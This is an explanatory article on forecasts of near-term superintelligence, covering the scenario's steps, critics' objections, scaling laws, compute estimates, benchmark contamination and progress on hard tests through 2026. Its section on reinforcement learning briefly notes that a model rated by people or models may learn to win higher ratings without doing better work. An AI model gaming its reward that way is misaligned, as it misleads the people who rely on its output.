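# Is superintelligence near? The arguments against, and the evidence on AI progress since 2019

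## What the superintelligence scenario claims and which steps it needs

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the idea in 2014, and for years afterwards it mostly interested philosophers and a small group of researchers. Interest grew as chatbots developed into systems that write software and work on open problems in mathematics. Some forecasters and some AI company leaders now expect superintelligence within a few years, because they think AI will soon take over the research that improves AI. Others expect progress to be slower or more limited.

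### How developers make a language model

The systems at issue are large language models, the software behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each is built around a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model produces from a given input. A training process finds the weights, rather than programmers writing them by hand.

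Training begins with pre-training. The model receives text, much of it from the internet, and computes how likely each possible next word is. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more likely. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, since all of these help predict text. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

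Post-training then makes a text predictor useful. Its most important tool is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the training program scores it, and the weights shift so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Sometimes the score comes from people's ratings. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. With an automatic check, a company can repeat the loop as often as it can afford without a human grader, and much of the argument about superintelligence depends on how much human work can be checked automatically.

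Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that ends up ground and then drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", while one that used a chain of thought checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. If developers also give a model tools, such as a web browser and a way to run code, it becomes an agent that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

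AI researchers use "compute" to mean both calculation and the chips that do it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer, and long chains of thought use a lot of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most claims about the speed of progress are based on benchmark scores.

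Recursive self-improvement means that AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. AI research is mental work like any other. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, tries it on a small model and studies the result. If AI does part of this work, better models arrive sooner, and those models can do a larger part. This loop doesn't necessarily lead to dramatic progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. An intelligence explosion is the stronger case, in which the loop speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, so progress keeps accelerating.

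### What "superintelligence" and "near" mean

The definition of superintelligence is fairly stable. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, defines it as AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer standard, roughly AI that can do anything people can do. People often confuse the two, and so mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of the other. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke in late 2024 of getting there "by 2026 or 2027", he meant AGI rather than superintelligence.

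Real AI systems do not progress evenly through the commonly described stages, which Business Today gives in *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* as single-task systems, AGI and then superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues call the systems' abilities "jagged", since the same model can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at something basic. A model may therefore be far beyond any human in one field while AGI, taken literally, is still some way off. Because the definition of superintelligence includes the words "virtually all", a machine that outclassed every mathematician but could not run a negotiation would not qualify.

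On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. A US government document on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about something as ordinary as a chatbot.

"Near" means within a few years, and people usually name dates from 2027 to 2030. The best-known version of the scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity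 ever builds'* reported that the group behind *AI 2027* had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. By November the group had moved back towards earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 disagrees that it is near, but may agree with most of the rest of the scenario.

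### The scenario as a chain

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reduces the scenario to three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. First, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and the feedback will dramatically speed up progress. Second, this faster progress will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. Third, those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

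People inside the industry describe a similar scenario. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he described models that could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human ability and then accelerate work in biology, weapons and economics. *AI 2027* is a detailed fictional version of this scenario. By the middle of 2027, AI agents at an invented company, OpenBrain, do most of the company's research and make its progress ten times as fast. They eventually produce a superhuman AI researcher.

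Williams's claims rest on others that their proponents usually take from the record of recent years. Written out in full, the scenario needs something like seven steps:

1. Measured ability keeps rising at about its recent pace.
2. The tests reflect real work, so that a model with high scores can also do the job.
3. Computing power, data and money keep growing.
4. The present method has no missing piece that only a new discovery could supply.
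5. Once AI does most AI research, that research speeds itself up.
6. Superiority in AI research spreads to other fields.
7. The world then changes fast.

These steps matter for different reasons. The tests serve as evidence, so if they don't reflect real work, forecasters lose much of their reason for naming a date, though superintelligence might still arrive on that date. Progress itself depends on computing power and slows if that stops growing, whatever anybody believes about benchmarks. The scenario also includes a fast transformation of the world, but superintelligence doesn't require one and could exist for years before most factories or hospitals looked any different.

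### Which objection attacks which step

A long-standing objection accepts that AI test scores are rising but doubts how well they reflect performance at real work. *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, argued that people test AI on what is easy to grade, "passing the bar exam, rather than practicing law", and that such tasks are also the easiest to train on. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evaluation gap", with systems doing better in controlled tests than in use.

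The same essay argues that AI might have gaps that nobody sees until it attempts the relevant work. It imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and looks set to win everything else until somebody notices that it has never faced an opponent. The essay's real example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose long chains of thought came from a new training approach and not from making models bigger. This shows that scale alone was not enough, but also that researchers found the missing ingredient within two years of GPT-4, the model that lacked it. The essay's other argument holds up better. It compares AI to a speedboat crossing an ocean of unknown width, because we can see that AI is progressing fast without knowing how far it still has to go.

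Objections about chips, electricity, data and finance apply to the growth of inputs. They also apply to self-accelerating research, because even automated researchers need compute to run experiments. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mainly because of AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains about as much of the speed-up as AI's help with the research does.

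His other objection is that METR's findings, even if correct, are about AI research and give no reason to expect superiority in other fields, where progress may have to wait for someone to collect new data. Tadepalli calls a bottleneck of this general kind plausible but admits he has not thought about it enough to enter the debate. His logical point does not depend on the bottleneck, since it is only that METR's findings should not change the mind of someone who already doubted that superiority would spread.

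The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He adds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is, in any ordinary sense, more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass humans. This is a fair answer to Pinker's objection to a single scale, but a much weaker one to his point about experiments, because in a field where knowledge comes from slow trials on patients or crops, "at some point" could be a long way off.

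Some critics doubt that society will change so quickly, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal technology". Their objection does not count against most of the earlier steps. Two further objections are not aimed at any particular step. Williams notes that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years is such a claim. This is a reason to start from a low probability, which evidence can then raise. The linguist Emily Bender objects, in the *Prospect* article, to the way news coverage treats industry insiders as the experts. She may well be right, but this does not affect whether the steps are true.

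### Direction, speed and scale

Most of these critics accept that AI is improving. Williams uses the term "responsible AI scepticism" for the position of people who accept rapid progress, do not expect the technology to "hit a wall", and see no human ability that a machine could not in principle reproduce. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among them and is broadly sympathetic himself. These sceptics expect self-improvement to be slower than the scenario claims, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation to be more gradual. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

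Williams, himself a sceptic, knows of no knockdown argument against the scenario. He warns that responsible sceptics must therefore allow that it might be true, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also holds that the best sceptical arguments don't challenge the direction of change the scenario predicts, and that this matters a great deal. It does matter, but a forecast that gets the direction right and the date wrong by thirty years is a poor guide to what a government should do in the next year.

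### Why a chain of likely steps can be unlikely

A reader can find each of the seven steps likely and still reasonably doubt the whole scenario. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding. (This and all the probabilities that follow are invented.) If the steps are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is still only 48 per cent.

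The calculation is easy to abuse. The correct rule multiplies conditional probabilities: the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. These can be much higher than the chances of the same steps taken alone, because the steps tend to stand or fall together. Say there is a three-in-four chance that the present method can go all the way, in which case each step holds with probability 0.96, and a one-in-four chance that it cannot, in which case each holds with probability 0.32. Averaged over the two cases, every step still has its 80 per cent:

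0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.80

But the chance that all seven hold is now

0.75 × 0.96⁷ + 0.25 × 0.32⁷ ≈ 0.56

That is 56 per cent, compared with 21 per cent from simple multiplication, and nobody could tell the difference by asking about each step separately.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also counts only one route to superintelligence. If the supply of chips stalls, more efficient training methods might make up the loss. If the current method lacks something, somebody may find it in time. If there is a 15 per cent chance of getting there by another such route after the chain fails, the overall probability rises from 21 per cent to about 33 per cent (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.15).

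Whoever breaks the scenario into steps also chooses how many there are. Williams's three claims come to 51 per cent and the seven steps to 21 per cent if each claim or step is given a probability of 80 per cent, although both describe the same scenario. Anyone who splits a forecast into more steps has to raise the probability of each to keep the overall probability the same, and a sceptic who doesn't can make almost any future look unlikely.

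## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: what changed between 2019 and 2023

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs that soon stopped making sense. GPT-3, from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls "mostly absent" in GPT-2. GPT-4 passed many exams written for people. All three models use the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and learned mainly by predicting text. The biggest difference is how much computation OpenAI used to train them. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore rely heavily on this period as evidence, arguing that if more computation produced GPT-4, even more might produce something far better.

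### The scaling laws

Researchers judge pre-training by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. A model that gave the right token a 14 per cent chance every time would have a loss of about 1.97. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are mostly the network's weights. The loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law, on which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent for compute was about 0.050, which makes that cut about 11 per cent (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). The shape of the network hardly mattered. They advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger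 model. With a tenfold budget, the model should be 5.5 times as large but the training text only 1.8 times as long.

That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

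Their formula for the loss is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for having finite text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were off, mainly because the fitting software had stopped too early. They reconstructed the data from a graph and refitted it:

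L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This is enough to work out what ten times more compute buys. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations: roughly two per parameter per token to make each prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With ten times the compute, N and D can each grow by √10, or about 3.2. For Chinchilla the numbers are:

| | Floor | Model penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
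|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

The part of the loss that training can remove falls by a third, but the total falls by less than 3 per cent. The geometric mean of the probability given to the right token rises only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent for ten times the money. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a small average gain can come from a large gain on the few tokens that carry the answer to a sum or the logic of an argument, but we cannot tell from the formula which tokens improved.

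Scaling laws are not laws of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local fits to data, since different ranges can have different slopes. They have still passed at least one hard test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, using a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

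### How much compute went in

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens therefore gives 3.15 × 10²³ training operations.

GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Similar text used by Kaplan's team averaged about 4.2 bytes per token, so 40 gigabytes is about 9.5 billion tokens, and one pass through them takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI probably made many passes. Ten would bring the total to about 9 × 10²⁰ operations.

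OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, has estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The general trend gives a similar number. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and at that rate GPT-3's total would have reached 1.7 × 10²⁵ by March 2023.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (operations) |
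|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB, about 9.5 billion tokens | at least 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | not published | not published | about 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

Based on these figures, training GPT-4 took about 60 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and over 20,000 times as much as training GPT-2 if GPT-2 made ten passes over its training data.

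Better methods also made training more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 70 over the 49 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Multiplying this factor by the growth in training compute gives an increase in effective compute of about 1.6 million times.

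The factor of 70 is probably too high for this period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the gains. They removed inventions one at a time from small models, and compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network. They could account for a gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM by 2023. The switch to Transformers made up a factor of 352 of this, but GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The remaining gains come to a factor of about 10, which would put the growth in effective compute nearer 200,000 times. This leaves out better selection of training text, which they thought might add up to a factor of three but was too uncertain to count. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so applying these results to GPT-4 requires a large extrapolation.

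By either estimate, most of the growth in effective compute came from spending. Gundlach and colleagues add that the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so a company that stopped buying compute would also lose much of its apparent progress in methods. A later section covers whether the spending can continue.

### What the scores showed

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to professional medicine and law. Guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent when the benchmark was released in 2020, and Chinchilla reached 67.5 per cent in 2022. HumanEval measures whether a model can write short Python functions that pass automated tests. GPT-3 solved none of the problems when OpenAI released the benchmark in 2021.

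The MATH benchmark consists of problems from American school mathematics competitions, and a program checks the final answer. The best models solved about 7 per cent of the problems when it came out in 2021. Google's Minerva, a model trained further on scientific and mathematical text, solved about 50 per cent the following year.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on benchmarks and on a long list of exams:

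| Test | What it asks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Uniform Bar Exam | Legal multiple choice and essays | 213/400 | 298/400 |
| LSAT | Reading and logic for law school entry | 149 | 163 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (2020) | Advanced school biology | 43/150 | 87/150 |
| AP English Literature | Multiple choice and essays for school pupils | 2/5 | 2/5 |
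| Leetcode (hard) | Difficult programming puzzles | 0/45 | 3/45 |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern in their scores is still informative. GPT-4 improved most on tests of broad knowledge and least on essays and multi-step problem-solving. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for pupils of about 15, it scored 30 out of 150, below both GPT-3.5's 36 and the 37.5 that a blank answer sheet would get.

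Post-training, which taught GPT-4 to follow instructions, contributed little to its exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the version with only pre-training did as well on average as the finished one. Post-training did make the model better at doing what users wanted. People preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 per cent of prompts.

### Whether the scores were real

A model that has read an exam during training may remember the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam questions had been in GPT-4's training text. For each exam, it scored the model again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It dropped BIG-bench, a large benchmark, because parts of it had accidentally been included in the training text. It also trained GPT-4 on part of the practice material for GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics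 problems, so the model's 92 per cent on that test is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks.

Outsiders cannot check any of this without the training text. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for legal questions, makes this point about the claim that GPT-4's training text did not include the bar exam.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The exam was released in June 2023, after GPT-4, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It earned 49 of the 229 marks on questions without images. If it had done equally well on the questions with images, it would have placed between the 80th and 90th percentile of applicants. That percentile is misleading on its own, because GPT-4 missed nearly four-fifths of the marks on the questions it was given.

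The percentile that drew most attention was GPT-4's place in the top tenth of bar exam candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced it to a chart of results from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so the figure compares GPT-4 with an unusually weak group. He gives these estimates instead:

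| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 15th |

The estimates for first-time and successful candidates assume that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion. Even so, his argument about the February group is convincing. Whoever is right, GPT-4 improved a great deal. It scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, and that gain doesn't depend on which group of humans it is compared with. After the correction, however, the results no longer suggest that GPT-4 wrote legal essays better than most lawyers could.

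### Whether abilities appeared suddenly

A smoothly falling loss does not guarantee smooth progress in what a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In arithmetic, a standard example, small models got almost every sum wrong and larger ones suddenly got many right. If abilities arrive this way, the next model might gain a dangerous one without warning.

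Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability p, and a sum counts as correct only if all five digits are right. The chance of a correct sum is then about p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 per cent to 33 to 77. The model improves gradually, but all-or-nothing scoring makes its arithmetic ability seem to appear suddenly.

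"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When GPT-3 models got credit for each correct digit in arithmetic problems, the jump became a smooth rise. With strict marking but many more problems, the smaller models got a few right, which the shorter test had missed. On BIG-bench, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Choosing a strict enough measure also produced "emergence" in image models.

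The bar exam is a similar case. In late 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* found that a GPT-3.5 model was failing the multiple-choice part. But its second choice was often right when its first was wrong, and in five of seven subjects its top two choices included the right answer more often than human candidates answered correctly. The model was closer to passing than its score suggested, and GPT-4 passed a few months later.

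Critics of the mirage argument answer that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, a smooth measure that Schaeffer's team used for multiple-choice questions. The score depends partly on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong options, so it can improve even if the model gets no better at finding the right one. The paper reports that some abilities stay at chance until the pre-training loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold still appears with smooth measures. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues offer another explanation of emergent abilities, that models combine memory and knowledge of language with a growing skill at learning from examples in the prompt.

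Schaeffer's team showed that many apparent leaps were produced by the scoring method, though not that all of them were. This is only limited reassurance for planning, because a program with one wrong line may be useless, so users can still see a sudden jump when the underlying improvement is gradual. The result does offer a way to predict such jumps, if researchers choose the right measure in advance. OpenAI did this for part of HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems of a given difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on a reasoning task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

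### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this record in a long essay, "Situational Awareness". He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size by 2027 would produce models that could do the work of an AI researcher. He attributed progress to compute and algorithms, each improving about threefold a year, and to "unhobbling", which *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024) explains as removing limitations such as a lack of memory or an inability to use computing tools.

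His growth rates were reasonable. If compute grows 4.1 times a year and efficiency doubles every eight months, effective compute grows nearly twelvefold a year, slightly faster than he assumed. But over four years it grows by a factor of about 18,000, well short of the 200,000 or more between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The earlier jump was so large partly because GPT-2 was cheap to train, and a company can go from a small budget to a large one only once. Unhobbling would have to make up the difference for another jump to be as large.

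The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the forecast extrapolates beyond its evidence. He argued that GPT-4 was not the equal of a smart high-school student, and that labeling levels of compute with levels of schooling assumes what the chart is supposed to prove. The exam results support him. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, but lower than a blank answer sheet would have scored in a competition for 15-year-olds. A model with such uneven results has no single place on a scale of school years, so "a jump of the same size" has no clear meaning.

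The scaling laws do not provide one either. On the refitted formula, a well-designed model with a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute would have a loss about 0.65 higher. Ten thousand times more compute than Chinchilla's would lower the loss by about 0.13, because Chinchilla's loss is only 0.16 above the formula's floor. Measured by loss, the second ten-thousandfold increase brings a fifth of the improvement of the first. It might still matter more, if the remaining errors are mostly failures of reasoning and not of grammar or common knowledge. Nobody can tell from the formula whether it would, and a forecast of automated researchers depends on the answer.

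Defenders of the forecast can fairly answer that betting against a trend is also risky. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one commenter objected that the argument merely extends a trendline and that such predictions have an unreliable record. Another answered that predictions of a trend's end have a much worse record than predictions that it will continue, even though every trend ends eventually. Nautilus agreed that AI would soon outsmart humans but expected shortages of energy and data to prevent an intelligence explosion.

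The record up to 2023 therefore justified expecting better models from more compute, but not predicting when automated researchers would arrive. Aschenbrenner was right to expect progress from more than compute alone, as o1 showed within months of his essay. But nobody could have predicted from the trend across GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 how much o1's training method would add.

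## Progress on the hardest tests from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with about 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought better, and to the extra time it spent thinking. Other companies adopted the approach within months. Scores on hard tests have risen faster since 2024 than before, especially in the fields where this kind of training works best.

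### Training on tasks that a program can check

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models relies on checkable tasks, which a program can mark automatically. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a problem that has a checker.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
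3. The checker gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning.
4. The program works out how far each attempt lies above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one a push of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves.

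DeepSeek applied this to a model that had been given no human-written examples of how to reason through the problems. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its chains of thought also grew longer, without any instruction to write more.

Models improved most at mathematics and programming because software can check answers quickly and developers can produce new problems in bulk. By contrast, a person or another model has to judge a business plan, which is slower, and the model in training may learn to get higher ratings without writing better plans. OpenAI's own comparison fits this explanation. People strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

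Some researchers doubt that the training adds any new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after it. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. The training therefore seemed mainly to make models more reliable at what they could already do. But reliability matters a great deal in long tasks. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 tries. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

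### One score from many tests

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has one number, its ability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they predict a score:

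score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, models with abilities of 130, 150 and 170 would score 27, 73 and 95 per cent respectively.

Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got. GPT-4 and the newest models have few useful tests in common, but models from the years between took both old and new tests and so connect the two ends. Only differences between ability and difficulty affect the formula, which leaves Epoch free to choose the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

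| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Scores on the index rose by about 9 points a year in the 21 months from GPT-4 to the full release of o1, and by about 14 points a year in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch used many more models in its own analysis and found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In its September 2026 update, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once, around the time reasoning models arrived, and has been fairly steady since.

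A point on the index is defined only as a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a score a third higher, such as GPT-6 Astra's 167 against GPT-4's 126, doesn't mean a model is a third more capable. Ten points at the top of the scale may also be worth more or less to a user, or to a company automating its research, than ten points at the bottom. A single number also hides uneven progress across tasks. Most of the benchmarks have definite answers, and many are in mathematics, science and coding, so the index probably exaggerates how much faster AI has improved at everything else.

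Small errors also matter more near the top of a test. On the invented benchmark above, the difference between 97 and 99 per cent corresponds to 11 points of ability, or more than nine months of progress at the recent rate. Two wrong answers in the answer key of a 100-question test could hide that much progress. Fitting many benchmarks together reduces this problem, but only if enough of them are still hard.

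### How long the hard tests lasted

SWE-bench gives a model a real fault report from an open-source program and runs tests on the repaired code. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions from specialists in dozens of fields. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, at the level of research. (On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a later section discusses, scores rose even faster.)

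| Test | First published | Best score then | Later score | Changes to the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2% | 81% (November 2025) | OpenAI selected 500 of the 2,294 tasks in August 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | about 57% (April 2026) | Organisers cut it from 3,000 questions to 2,500 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% (September 2026) | Epoch replaced the 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 |

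Tier 4 lasted 14 months before Epoch declared it saturated. The first and last scores come from different versions of the test, and Epoch's revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, removing them would have raised a score of 5 per cent to only about 9 per cent.

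The errors in Humanity's Last Exam are harder to dismiss. Its organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low early scores. The filter also let through questions with wrong official answers, because models that answered them correctly were marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers in chemistry and biology. The organisers' own review found a lower rate of about 18 per cent.

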